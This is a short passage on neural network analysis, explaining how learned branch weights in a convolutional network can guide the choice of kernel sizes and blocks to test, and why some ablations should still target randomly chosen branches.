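The weights are also useful for choosing hypotheses. In the video-game search, falling weights on 5×5 convolutions correctly indicated the better kernel size for a new network. With 16 blocks and thousands of channels to choose from, a researcher can reasonably start with a block whose weights shift strongly between images. Some removals should still target randomly chosen blocks and branches, because testing only the branches with large weights would miss any lightly weighted branch that the network needs.
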